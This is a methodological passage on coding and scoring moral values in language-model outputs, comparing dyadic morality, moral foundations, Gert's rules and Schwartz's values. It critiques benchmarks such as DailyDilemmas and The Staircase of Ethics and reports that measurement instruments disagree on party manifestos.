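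Seeing an act as harmful makes it seem wrong, and seeing it as wrong makes it seem more harmful. This loop could explain how a matter of taste becomes a moral issue. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* gives the example of smoking, which people came to condemn once they learned that secondhand smoke harms children. It also notes that both sides of a dispute can appeal to harm. Supporters of vaccination point to measles, while opponents claim that vaccines cause autism.

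Gray's later work, including the 2025 book *Outraged*, traces political conflict to different assumptions about who is vulnerable. Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by Womick, Kubin and Gray that sorts the targets people disagree about into four clusters: the environment, the "othered", the powerful and the divine. Liberals tended to divide the world into vulnerable groups and their oppressors, while conservatives saw vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. Changing these assumptions in experiments also changed moral judgments. This suggests that coders should record whom a language model's outputs treat as vulnerable, since two models could mention harm equally often but to different victims.

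### An algebraic version

Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, turns the theory into equations so that software can calculate with it. The main one is

W = k(A × P × H)^α

W is the perceived wrongness, A is the agent's intentionality, P is the patient's vulnerability, and H is how clearly the act causes the harm. The weight k is larger for acts that break a taboo. The exponent α describes how sensitive a community is. With A = 0.8, P = 0.5, H = 0.5 and k = 1, W is 0.20 if α is 1, 0.45 if α is 0.5, and 0.04 if α is 2.

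Varshney introduces the multiplication as a placeholder and keeps it in this final version without testing it against people's judgments. Multiplying sensibly makes W zero if any part is missing, so breaking a rock does not wrong it. But an average or some other rule might fit people's judgments better. Varshney also leaves estimating k and α to future work, though the choice of α never changes how two acts with the same k rank.

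Varshney writes typecasting as A ∝ 1/P. If A were the thief's agency and P the victim's vulnerability, A × P would be constant, and wrongness would no longer depend on either. The constraint makes sense only within one person, so each person needs separate ratings for agency and vulnerability. Varshney also uses H for the size of the harm in one passage and the clarity of its cause in another. If H means only the clarity of the cause, stealing £5 and stealing £5,000 from the same person can get the same score.

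Varshney divides a group's vulnerability by the number of members, to reflect the finding that people care less about each victim as the number grows. If ten employees together have a vulnerability of 0.8, each has 0.08. A coder who applied this rule would get very different scores for "the staff" and for one named employee, and no data show that the difference should be tenfold.

### Are there harmless wrongs?

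MFT's defenders have long cited acts that people condemn even though nobody gets hurt. In an unpublished experiment from 2000, Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy told participants about a brother and sister who have secret, loving, consensual sex, and assured them that it did no harm. Participants still called it wrong but ran out of reasons, which the researchers called moral dumbfounding. Many psychologists concluded that purity judgments do not depend on harm.

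Schein and Gray object that the researchers, not the participants, decided what was harmless. In a 1993 study of adults in Philadelphia and Brazil, 64 percent thought consensual incest deserved punishment, and 59 percent named someone it damaged. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) repeated the dumbfounding experiment but also asked whether participants believed the sex would have no bad consequences. Participants did not believe this, even after interviewers argued the point with them. The original experiment did not remove perceived harm, so it cannot show that people condemn incest without it. But the new results do not show that perceived harm caused the condemnation either, since thinking an act is wrong may lead people to expect bad consequences from it.

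Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) tested whether people judge an act wrong first and invent victims later to justify the judgment. Participants rated the immorality and harmfulness of clearly harmful acts such as murder, harmless acts such as taking the bus, and supposedly harmless wrongs such as rubbing faeces on a Bible. Half had plenty of time to think, and half had to answer quickly. If people invented the harm later, the hurried group should have seen less of it, but they saw more. In another experiment, participants who had just read about acts such as Bible desecration saw more suffering in pictures of children, but not more boredom. In a third, reading about flag burning or sex with a chicken made unrelated injuries seem more painful, but did not make Chinese characters seem more unpleasant.

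These results are good evidence that people see harm quickly and without much reasoning. They show less about what causes condemnation, because they demonstrate completion, in which people see a wrong and then sense a victim, and MFT can accept that this happens. Experiments with invented verbs test the opposite direction, from harm to condemnation. In *Promiscuous Condemnation*, participants often judged meaningless acts such as "John pelled" to be immoral, especially if the sentence mentioned intention or suffering. Signs of harm can therefore cause condemnation on their own. But MFT also holds that harm is sufficient for a wrong, and the two theories disagree about whether it is necessary.

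Gray and Keeney (2015) instead questioned the test material. The usual purity scenarios, such as selling one's soul or rolling in urine, are much weirder than the usual harm scenarios, and often less severe. An apparent difference between purity and harm might therefore reflect how weird or severe the acts are. For example, an earlier study found that intention mattered less when people judged incest than when they judged murder. But people also rate murder as the worse act, which leaves more room for intention to make a difference. When Gray and Keeney used examples of impurity that participants had suggested, such as prostitution, the apparent differences between purity and harm disappeared.

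They also found that perceived harm predicted condemnation of the standard purity scenarios (r = 0.70), and that judgments of harm and purity correlated above 0.87. A correlation of 0.70 means that perceived harm accounts for about half of the variation in condemnation, which is a lot but leaves room for other factors. A correlation above 0.87 does not show that the judgments have one source, since a person who is strict about everything will score high on both. The studies are a serious problem for the idea of five separate mental mechanisms, but not for five topics that readers can tell apart. Schein and Gray therefore go too far when they repeat, in *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the claim that such studies "disconfirmed moral foundations theory on its own terms".

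Rottman and Young (2019) found that people judged a harmful act to be worse when it happened more often or on a larger scale, but that their judgments of purity violations such as sacrilege barely changed. This difference is harder to explain away, because if people condemned sacrilege for the damage it does, they should usually judge more of it to be worse. Weirdness probably doesn't explain the difference, since people remain sensitive to scale when they judge acts that are both weird and harmful.

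*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, a review from Gray's side of the debate, concludes that psychologists define purity poorly and measure it inconsistently, with test items that range from selling one's soul to keeping an untidy home. Some of the difference between purity and harm could therefore depend on which items a study includes.

### Could the theory be wrong?

If people can perceive harm to a soul, a nation or the idea of purity, almost any condemned act will have a victim. SPSP's *Volkswagen Moral Psychology* grants that TDM is parsimonious and could replace MFT if true, but asks whether its claims are "too good to be true". One reason for doubt is that the claim that all morality is about harm sounds bold if harm means ordinary suffering, but its supporters defend it with a much wider definition. Changes in the theory's wording give this doubt some support. In 2012, Gray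 and colleagues wrote of a suffering patient and named pain as a key element, while the 2018 version requires only damage to something that seems vulnerable.

Schein and Gray reply that perceived harm is measurable, because researchers can ask people how harmful an act seems. They say their theory would be false if perceived harm had no causal link to perceived immorality after controlling for norms and feelings. The theory is therefore refutable in principle, but passing this test would be weak evidence for it over MFT, which also predicts such a link for many acts. A more informative test is whether people condemn acts in which they sincerely see no victim. Schein and Gray expect such cases to be rare and unstable, but they do not say how many would count against their theory.

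A defender of TDM could reply to Rottman and Young that a soul is either damned or not, so repeating a sacrilege adds no harm. This may be true, but the theory did not predict it. Schein and Gray's response to a Chinese study is also hard to reconcile with their criticism of MFT researchers for overriding what participants report about harm. Participants in the study rated refusing to give an elderly person a bus seat as more immoral than murdering that person, and Schein and Gray suspect that the study measured politeness instead of morality.

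Schein and Gray accuse MFT of the same flexibility. Haidt has called foundations "little switches in the brain", while Graham and colleagues later wrote that they are "not spots in the brain". Replying to Gray and Keeney in 2015, Graham wrote that there are both similarities and differences between kinds of moral judgment, a claim Schein and Gray say no result could contradict. The accusation is fair against a version of MFT that makes no prediction about how separate the foundations are.

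Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, argue that the dyad may be too simple to cover several findings about blame. In one of Tannenbaum's studies, people considered beating a woman a worse act than beating a cat, but thought the man who beat the cat had the worse character. Schein and Gray answer that beating a cat suggests a greater general capacity for cruelty. On Kürthy's rival account, a harmful act seems wrong only if people also see it as unjust. Few people, for example, would condemn a dentist for causing pain to a patient who had agreed to the treatment.

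This dispute affects how coders should work, even though they do not have to settle it. A coder who is free to imagine a victim will find one in nearly every answer, and the coding will then seem to confirm the theory. The protocol therefore has to separate harms in the text from harms the coder imagines.

### A coding protocol

No standard procedure exists for coding model outputs with TDM. The following steps turn its definition into one.

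1. **Find the acts.** List each act that the answer treats as wrong or advises the user to avoid.
2. **Mark the parts.** For each act, copy the words that identify the agent, the act and the patient. If a part is missing, write "missing" instead of guessing. Give each patient a separate row.
3. **Rate three things from 0 to 4.** Rate how far the agent intends the damage, how vulnerable the patient is, and how directly the act causes the damage. Follow the text's account of events, and note the size of the damage in words.
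4. **Record who asserts the harm.** It can be the model, the user, or someone the answer quotes. Note also whether the answer accepts, doubts or denies it.
5. **Mark the deciding harm.** Record which one, if any, the answer uses to support its recommendation.

The fourth step distinguishes "Vaccines cause autism" from "Some parents fear that vaccines cause autism, but they don't", although both sentences contain an agent, a patient and damage. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) similarly apply TDM to AI design, arguing that a formal model of moral judgment has to represent the perceiver as well as the agent, the action and the patient.

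Ratings suit TDM better than yes-or-no labels. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* criticises TDM for defining moral situations by a fixed set of necessary and sufficient conditions, although people's categories shift with context. Schein and Gray partly answer this criticism by describing the template as fuzzy, but it still applies when a coder reduces the template to a checklist.

Wording can also mislead coders about who is responsible. Niemi and Young (2016) review studies in which people saw victims as more of a cause when a passive sentence made the victim its subject, as in "X was assaulted by Y". When one person forced another to do wrong, participants put more weight on the forcing if the description focused on the person doing the forcing. Coders should therefore rewrite each passive sentence in the active voice before rating it, and mark the agent as missing if they can't.

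Varshney suggests that language models can identify and rate the agent, patient and harm in a text, but reports no accuracy figures for this. Researchers would have to check the models' labels against those of human coders, as with any other instrument. The check should include texts that mention no victim, because a model trained on human writing may have learned to identify one anyway.

### The family-shop answer, victim by victim

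In the answer about the brother and the till, a coder who follows the protocol finds three pairs. The ratings are invented but plausible.

| Agent and patient | Words in the answer | Intention | Vulnerability | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother, staff | "unfair to the staff whose hours were cut" | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Brother, family | "belongs to the whole family" | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| User, brother | "is not humiliated" | 1 | 3 | 3 |

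The user reports that the brother took the money, but only the model's answer mentions the staff. The answer presents the brother's humiliation as a risk to avoid. As before, the harm to the staff and the family supports telling the father, while the possible harm to the brother affects only how to do it.

The staff row is the hardest to rate because "Hours were cut" leaves out who cut them. It was probably the father, but the answer links the cut to the loss the brother caused. The coder therefore treats the brother as the agent and gives causation a 2. Another coder might treat the father as the agent, or rate the brother's intention 0 because he meant to take money, not to hurt the staff.

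The second human coder, who also codes what the situation plainly involves, might add a fourth pair in which the brother betrays his father. That reading is reasonable, but the answer doesn't mention the father suffering. The coder would be completing the dyad, so the row should carry the note "supplied by coder".

These ratings also show why the placeholder in Varshney's formula matters. If a researcher adds the three ratings, the harm to the family scores 9 and the harm to the staff scores 8. If the researcher multiplies them, the harm to the family scores 16 and the harm to the staff scores 18. Which harm in the answer ranks as most serious depends on an untested arithmetic rule, so it is better to report the three ratings separately.

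The brother is the agent in two rows and the patient in the third. Typecasting predicts that a coder who has just rated him as a thief will underrate his vulnerability. Having a different coder rate each row would reduce this effect. The answer holds the brother responsible and still protects him from humiliation, a combination that people find difficult, according to the theory.

TDM also changes how a coder reads "unfair". Under MFT the word placed the staff's complaint under fairness, but under TDM it describes a harm to them. Kürthy sets out a rival view on which this reading misses the important part, the injustice, because staff whose hours fell for lack of customers would suffer the same loss without anyone wronging them. A researcher who wants to allow for both views can add a column for whether the text calls the damage unjust.

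### Agents, patients and blame on Reddit

The closest large-scale application of TDM to text concerns blame. In *The Blame Game*, Xi and Singh (2023) collected 32,696 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. For each post, other users had judged either the author or someone else to be at fault. Xi and Singh used semantic role labelling, an automatic analysis of who does what to whom, to measure how often authors described themselves as the agent or the patient of a verb. They then tested whether these measures and many others predicted the verdict.

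Their results fit typecasting. The odds ratio for receiving the blame was 1.93 for authors who described themselves as agents and 0.53 for those who described themselves as patients. An odds ratio above 1 means blame becomes more likely as the measure rises by one unit. If the agent measure runs from 0 to 1, as it seems to, one unit is the difference between never and always being the agent. A more realistic rise of 0.1 would increase the odds of blame by only about 7 percent.

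The grammatical roles are also a rough substitute for the moral ones. In "I thanked my sister", the narrator is the agent and the sister is the patient, but nobody is harmed. The direction of causation is uncertain too, since narrators who know they did wrong may tell the story differently from those who feel wronged. The study therefore supports a claim about how narrators attract or avoid blame, but it does not test whether the software can find harms in a text.

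Counts of moral words had almost no relation to the verdict. For words that described the author, the odds ratio was 0.97 for harm words and 0.99 for care words. These figures are not directly comparable with those for agents and patients, because the units differ. It is also unclear which word list the team used, because they name the eMFD but give its size as 2,041 words, which fits MFD 2.0 better.

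Even a perfect list of harm words could not replace the protocol, because harm in TDM is a relation between an agent and a patient. The list would flag "The storm injured him", which has no agent, and miss "She read his diary aloud at dinner", which describes an obvious wrong without a harm word. Schein and Gray open their paper with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried". More than 80 percent of people quickly judge acts like this immoral, although the verb means nothing.

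This is also why TDM has no standard word list. Anyone building one would have to list every possible agent, patient and damaging act, then specify which combinations count. Schein and Gray estimate for illustration that 5 kinds of agent, 20 kinds of act and 15 kinds of patient would allow 1,500 combinations. The harm words in the MFT dictionaries cover only part of this range, because the dictionaries put disloyalty and degradation in other categories.

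### Ten rules against causing harm

Bernard Gert's Common Morality, a list of ten rules, offers a simpler way to code harm. The first five rules forbid causing harm directly, and the other five forbid conduct that usually leads to harm.

| Direct harms | Conduct that usually leads to harm |
|---|---|
| Do not kill | Do not deceive |
| Do not cause pain | Keep your promises |
| Do not disable | Do not cheat |
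| Do not deprive of freedom | Obey the law |
| Do not deprive of pleasure | Do your duty |

A coder marks each rule that an answer follows, breaks or discusses. The fixed list leaves less room for imagined victims, but it excludes some that TDM can include, such as a damaged soul. Gert allows people to break a rule for a good enough reason, so a coder should record whether an answer treats a violation as justified.

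Chen and colleagues, whose prompt had mixed success with these rules, give examples that show why this matters. In one, a doctor removes part of an unwilling patient's body because it is the only way to save the patient's life. Human coders and the prompted model both marked "do not cause pain" as relevant, but that label does not show whether the operation was right. In another, a person promises a grandfather to look after his dog, but develops an allergy and finds the dog a new home. The human coders marked "do your duty", but the model did not.

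In the family-shop answer, "is not humiliated" falls under "do not cause pain", if pain includes mental suffering. "Own up" falls under "do not deceive", so the scheme covers honesty, which the MAC codebook does not. The part about the staff is harder to code because no rule mentions wages. The first coder might use "do not cheat" because the answer calls their treatment unfair. The second would probably add "obey the law" because taking the money is theft, even though the answer never mentions the law.

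## Mapping value names onto a moral framework

Many studies record which option a model picks in a dilemma instead of coding its text. Each dilemma has two options, already labeled with value names such as "honesty" or "solidarity". The studies then sort these names into a framework using a crosswalk, a table that assigns each name to a category. This method takes little work and needs no free text, but the resulting profile depends on who chose the names and who drew up the table.

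### Where the names come from

A widely reused example is *DailyDilemmas*, for which Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write more than 50,000 everyday dilemmas. They started from short descriptions of actions in Social Chemistry, a collection of social norms drawn from Reddit, and chose actions that people disagree about. GPT-4 turned one of these, eating a food you don't like, into a dinner where a friend serves you such a dish and you must either force it down or admit the truth.

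For each option, GPT-4 then wrote a story of about 80 words about what could go wrong, listed the people affected, and named a value for each person, with a reason. The team dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, which left 301. They then sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, for a total of 1,360. The dinner received these names:

| Option | Person | Value names |
|---|---|---|
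| Eat the dish | You | Respect for others' effort, self-sacrifice |
| | Friend | Care, effort |
| | Other guests | Observance |
| | Health care provider | Professionalism, responsibility |
| Refuse it | You | Honesty, authenticity |
| | Friend | Effort, vulnerability |

The health care provider is there because the dish gives you food poisoning in GPT-4's story.

### Five frameworks and no printed crosswalk

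The team mapped the value names onto MFT and four other frameworks. The World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, has two scales. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy and equality). The team kept nine of Aristotle's eleven moral virtues, including courage, patience and truthfulness. The other two frameworks, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Plutchik's wheel of emotions, are not lists of moral values.

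Chiu and colleagues describe the frameworks but do not explain who assigned the value names to them or by what rule. The paper does not include a table of the assignments, an agreement rate between raters, or a count of the names each framework leaves out. Its human checks covered the dilemmas rather than the assignments. The researchers judged whether 90 dilemmas resembled 30 Reddit posts, and looked for the value names in the comments on five posts, where they found about 60 percent of them. The dataset is public, so others can draw up their own table of assignments.

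Many of the 301 value names would be hard to place in a moral framework, including "productivity", "risk" and "girlfriend". The list also includes violations, such as "betrayal", "deceit" and "injustice". If a mapping puts "betrayal" under loyalty without marking it as a vice, a model that picks the disloyal option is scored as loyal.

The definitions also allow some unexpected mappings. The paper's summary of MFT lists discipline and self-improvement under purity, so "discipline" and "personal growth" could count as purity. Fairness covers "justice and rights", which could include "right to health", although many readers would classify that as care.

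The other frameworks fit individual choices poorly. The World Values Survey scales compare societies using many people's survey answers, whereas DailyDilemmas can count a single decision to risk one's job against survival. Aristotle's truthfulness is mainly about presenting oneself without boasting or false modesty, but it accounts for more than half of the virtues in DailyDilemmas, so there it must include many other kinds of honesty.

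### Times selected minus times neglected

When a model picks an option, the names on that option count as selected and the names on the other as neglected. The score for a category is

score = (times selected − times neglected) / times the category occurs

If care occurs 200 times and the model selects it 120 times, the score is (120 − 80) / 200, or +20 percent. When a model answers every dilemma, a score of s means it selected the category (1 + s) / 2 of the time, which is 60 percent in this example.

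Chiu and colleagues tested six models that are now out of date: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku. All six favoured self-expression over survival and neglected safety, one of Maslow's needs. On fairness, Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku averaged −1.9 percent, about 9.5 points below the others. They describe the differences on truthfulness as huge, with GPT-4-turbo at +9.4 percent and Mixtral at −9.7. These scores mean that GPT-4-turbo chose the truthful side about 55 percent of the time and Mixtral about 45 percent.

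Even that comparison is uncertain, because Mixtral answered only 75 percent of the dilemmas after the team instructed it to pick one option. If its scores were divided by the total number of dilemmas, including those it refused, they are too close to zero. The scores also come from an unrepresentative sample if Mixtral refused mostly one kind of dilemma.

Random variation is a smaller concern. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values that reviews earlier tests, reports that GPT-4-turbo's choices on 100 dilemmas varied by only about one choice over five repeats. But stable choices can produce a misleading profile. The five frameworks also don't provide five independent results, because they all re-sort the same names from the same choices. Names such as "safety" probably contribute to the results for both survival and Maslow's safety need.

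### What the generator put in

Fairness makes up 35 percent of the MFT values in DailyDilemmas, more than any other foundation. This figure describes the dataset before any of the six models has answered. Chiu and colleagues attribute this large share to a strong preference for fairness in GPT-4, which wrote the dilemmas. The choice of seed actions, the prompts and the crosswalk could also have produced it. A broad definition of fairness would be enough to make the category large.

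A researcher who counted only selected values would mistake this base rate for a preference, because fairness would also make up about 35 percent of the values selected by a program that picked options at random. Dividing by the number of occurrences removes this error, but the generator still influences the score in other ways.

One is overlap, where both options carry names from the same category, so the model both selects and neglects that category whichever option it chooses. Suppose care is on both sides in 80 dilemmas and on one side in 20, with one name each time, and the model always picks the caring side when there is only one. It selects care 100 times and neglects it 80 times, for a score of 20 / 180, or +11 percent. A category that never overlaps would score +100 percent for the same behaviour. Broad categories are therefore likely to score closer to zero than narrow ones, because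 they overlap more often.

A category's score also depends on which values GPT-4 set against it. In one dilemma, an employee can keep a stable job or reveal that the company is hiding a drug's harmful side effects. A model that favours revealing the truth counts as neglecting job security, but it might well protect job security against a less important value. If choosing security in GPT-4's dilemmas usually means tolerating serious wrongdoing, every sensible model will seem to neglect security.

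Finally, "Action 1" always means doing the proposed act and "Action 2" means not doing it. In the team's test, the base version of Llama-2-70B answered "Action 1" to all 30 dilemmas. A model that always answers this way would still receive a value profile, made up of the value names GPT-4 tends to attach to acting.

### One name, two opposite results

The choice of crosswalk can reverse a finding even if the model's behaviour stays the same. In an invented example, a model's choices involve two value names that might belong to loyalty.

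| Name | Selected | Neglected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Solidarity | 5 | 20 | −15 |

The total is +5 if trust counts as loyalty and −15 if it does not, so the model appears either to favour loyalty slightly or to reject it. Dividing by the number of occurrences makes the contrast larger, with +8 percent (+5 / 65) if trust is counted and −60 percent (−15 / 25) if it is not.

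Either assignment is defensible. Trust holds groups together, which suggests loyalty, but MFD 2.0 lists "trust" as a fairness word. Moving the name to fairness would also add 20 to the fairness total. If that total were −10 without it, the move would turn loyalty negative and fairness positive.

Assigning each value name to a single category is part of the problem, because the same name can mean different things in different dilemmas. Trust is closer to loyalty between spouses and closer to fairness between a buyer and a seller. GPT-4 wrote a reason for each value name, so a coder could use that reason to categorize the name separately in each dilemma. That would take more work than sorting 301 names once, but it would use information that a name-by-name crosswalk discards. The crosswalk from MFT to MAC needed the same kind of context, because care could map to family, group or heroism.

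### Choosing an option is not choosing all its values

The score credits a model with every value name attached to the option it picks. For example, a model that advises eating the dish gets credit for professionalism, which is listed only because of an imagined doctor.

Some names even describe what an option damages. "Effort," for example, is attached to refusing the dish because the friend worked hard on the meal. The score treats these names as values the model endorses, when they only mark what is relevant to the option. A model that advises refusing the dish is therefore credited with valuing effort, even though its advice overrides the friend's effort.

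The same assumption appears in later work. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), which compares values in short and long answers, uses a DailyDilemmas case about whether Emma should disclose her health status. Disclosure is linked to honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and silence to self, independence and privacy. The study infers from a choice to disclose that the model prefers the first set to the second. If this meant that each value in the first set outranked each value in the second, a single choice would establish 18 preferences, even though the model may have chosen disclosure for honesty alone.

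Averaging over many dilemmas does not solve this if the same values keep appearing together. Suppose a model cares only about honesty, and that courage is on honesty's side in 60 dilemmas and against it in 10. Courage then scores (60 − 10) / 70, or +71 percent, although it played no part in any choice. Logistic regression can help by estimating all the categories at once:

log odds of choosing option 1 = sum over categories of w_f × (names from f on option 1 − names from f on option 2)

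w_f is the weight of category f. In the example, the weight for courage should be near zero, because the model follows honesty in the ten dilemmas where it conflicts with courage. If the two never conflicted, no statistical method could separate their effects.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) more simply keeps only the first name listed for each option, on the assumption that it is the most relevant. This leaves 358 samples and 10 values. The researchers also dropped "dishonesty" because most models never chose it, as expected for a vice. Keeping only the first name removes most of the undeserved credit, but it depends on the assumption about relevance being correct.

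*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) identifies the values behind each option in real Reddit dilemmas and groups them from the bottom up instead of using a ready-made framework. It then tests GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The results can't be distorted by a mapping onto MFT, but they are harder to compare with MFT studies and still depend on inferring values from choices. These follow-ups date from February 2026 or earlier, so none covers the models released since.

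### Schwartz's ten basic values

Another way to avoid a long list of names is to label each option directly. *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) does this twice, once with six foundations (the original five plus liberty) and once with Schwartz's ten basic values. Schwartz's theory covers the broad goals that guide people's lives, including some that have little to do with morality. He arranged the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

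In the table, the counts show how many options received each label in the study, and the nearest foundations are a suggestion.

| Value | Concern | Nearest foundation | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Liberty | 2,109 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | None | 1,543 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | None | 1,488 |
| Achievement | Personal success | None | 2,105 |
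| Power | Status and control | None | 1,592 |
| Security | Safety and stability | Care, authority | 6,005 |
| Conformity | Not breaking norms or harming others | Authority, care | 4,714 |
| Tradition | Respect for customs and religion | Authority, sanctity | 1,593 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Care, loyalty | 8,709 |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature | Care, fairness | 3,225 |

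Schwartz's power value has no counterpart in MFT because authority in MFT means respecting rank, not wanting it. Schwartz's theory has no separate category for fairness or purity.

Schwartz's scheme is useful for coding advice because many everyday dilemmas set a moral reason against a personal goal. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots affect people's priorities, took its dilemmas from a collection of Reddit posts mapped onto Schwartz's values. One is whether to accept a better job in another city or stay where a partner is happy. MFT covers the duty to the partner but has no label for ambition. The researchers also used only posts that explicitly mention considerations on both sides, so coders have less to guess.

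### Three models and a forced choice

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 5,000 stories, each with five increasingly serious dilemmas, and kept 3,302 after checking them by hand. In one story, you are short of money and find a wallet full of cash. Later a stranger demands it, and then somebody threatens you for it. Each dilemma has two options, so the set contains 33,020 in total.

GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-Plus each gave every option a single label. If at least two agreed, that label was used, and if all three differed, people chose the label. The labels didn't depend on lists of values attached to imagined bystanders, so this method avoids much of the undeserved credit in DailyDilemmas. But every option had to have a label, and the two options in a dilemma couldn't share one.

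These rules seem to affect many options. Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power account for about 6,700 options, or a fifth of the total. None of these four values has a counterpart in MFT, yet every one of these options also received a foundation. In the wallet story, for example, keeping the money for yourself doesn't uphold care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Such self-interested options may have been labeled liberty instead. Liberty is the second most common foundation, with 6,571 options, but only 2,109 options received self-direction, its nearest Schwartz value. At least two thirds of the liberty options therefore have a different Schwartz label, so a crosswalk that equated the two would be wrong for most of them.

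People settled only about forty disagreements, according to the paper. Its one worked example makes this hard to believe, because all three models disagree on two of its ten options. On another option, two models chose care but the final label is liberty, contrary to the majority rule. The final label matches GPT-4o-mini's on all ten options. One example can't establish how the rest of the data was labeled, but anyone reusing it should check whether the labels reflect a consensus.

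Twelve graduate students also reviewed the labels for 120 dilemmas, three students per dilemma, and approved 80.3 percent of the MFT labels and 83.5 percent of the Schwartz labels. They saw each label and answered yes or no. This test is easier to pass than one in which people choose the labels themselves, because a reader might accept both "care" and "liberty" for the same option.

The study then tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It scored each value as the share of times a model selected it, minus 0.5. This score is half the DailyDilemmas score. Care scored between +0.13 and +0.24 for every model, so the models chose it 63 to 74 percent of the time. Most models ranked the foundations in the order care, fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty, loyalty. With Schwartz's labels, universalism came first, followed by benevolence and security. The same choices therefore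 ranked liberty fifth of six foundations but self-direction fourth of ten Schwartz values. If selfish options were indeed labeled as liberty, its low rank may show only that models advise against selfishness.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have inconsistent preferences, but their main example shows a consistent order of care, then sanctity, then fairness. DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59 percent of the time, sanctity over fairness 57 percent, and care over fairness only 52 percent. Some of the Schwartz results do form a cycle. Claude preferred self-direction to conformity, conformity to stimulation, and stimulation to self-direction. But Claude's rate for the last pair is exactly 0.40, and other models' rates for it are 0.20 and 0.40, which suggests that the pair occurs in only about five dilemmas. The stories also differ from pair to pair, so a model with steady principles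 could produce a cycle because the stakes differ.

### A defensible crosswalk

A researcher who still wants to convert value names into foundations can reduce these errors with the following steps.

1. **Assign names in context.** Show raters the dilemma, the option and the reason for the name. Have them mark whether the option upholds the value or damages it.
2. **Allow several categories or none.** Report how many names each framework leaves out, and what share of all occurrences they represent.
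3. **Use independent raters.** At least two people should choose categories separately, as when coding text. If a prompted model does the first pass over a large set, they can check a sample.
4. **Publish the whole table.** Include each rater's choices, so that readers can see which names were disputed.
5. **Move the disputed names and run the analysis again.** Ten names with two possible homes each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 crosswalks, which a computer can score in moments. Report the range. If a foundation's score changes sign, the data do not show whether the model favours it.
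6. **Score some dummy models.** One should pick at random and another should always pick "Action 1". A real model's profile means little if it resembles either of theirs.

Even a careful crosswalk can't recover what a forced choice leaves out. DailyDilemmas contains a close relative of the family-shop case, in which John must decide whether to report a sister who steals from their mother's savings to buy drugs. Suppose the family-shop dilemma carried these invented names:

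| Option | Value names |
|---|---|
| Tell your father | Honesty, fairness, trust |
| Do not tell him | Solidarity, compassion, family unity |

The model advises the user to tell the father, so the scoring counts compassion as neglected. But the model also advises speaking to the brother first so that he "is not humiliated", and both human coders labelled that advice as care. An answer that advised going straight to the father would get the same score.

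Coding the text itself with Schwartz's values captures the compassion but loses other distinctions. Both coders would assign benevolence to the brother's humiliation and probably to the family's claim to the money, since each concerns the welfare of people close to the user. The complaint about the staff could be benevolence or universalism, depending on whether employees of a family shop count as close. The second coder might add conformity for turning to the father, since in Schwartz's scheme that value includes honouring one's parents. Although the scheme includes ambition and pleasure, it would probably give the humiliation and the claim to the money the same label, while MAC separates them as family and property.

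## How the choice of scheme and instrument changes conclusions about models

A researcher can get a different moral profile from the same model outputs by changing the instrument, for example by replacing a word list with a classifier, or by changing the theory. If two instruments for MFT's loyalty foundation rank the same texts differently, at least one of them measures loyalty badly. But an MFT coder and a MAC coder can disagree and both be right, because they classify the text by different criteria.

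### Six instruments on the same manifestos

The fullest comparison of instruments comes from political science. In *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, Stecker and Hopp (2025) applied six instruments to 810 election manifestos from 324 parties in 29 countries. They used the three main word lists, the seed-word method DDR, the questionnaire-based method CCR and the fine-tuned classifier MoralBERT. They scored every sentence in English, using existing translations where necessary, kept the virtue and vice poles separate, and averaged the scores for each manifesto. The manifestos average nearly 1,200 sentences, so short texts alone do not explain the disagreements they found between instruments.

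To measure agreement, they used Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of manifestos. Leaving ties aside,

τ = share of pairs that both instruments put in the same order − share that they put in opposite orders

τ was close to zero for almost every pair of instruments when averaged over the foundations. Only the MFD and MFD 2.0 clearly agreed, and Stecker and Hopp attribute this to the vocabulary the two dictionaries share. The eMFD had no relation to either of them, although all three count words.

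The instruments also differ in how well they distinguish the foundations. The table shows how strongly scores for different foundations and poles correlated within each instrument.

| Instrument | τ between foundations | Average score | Standard deviation / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFD | About 0 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| MFD 2.0 | About 0 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| eMFD | Mostly 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| DDR | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
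| CCR | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| MoralBERT | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.04 | 1.19 |

A τ of 0.6 to 0.9 means DDR's scores for two foundations put 80 to 95 percent of manifesto pairs in the same order. A manifesto that scores high for sanctity will therefore nearly always score high for care too. DDR seems to measure how far a text resembles moral language in general, and a researcher who used it to say which foundation a text stresses would be relying on very small differences between scores.

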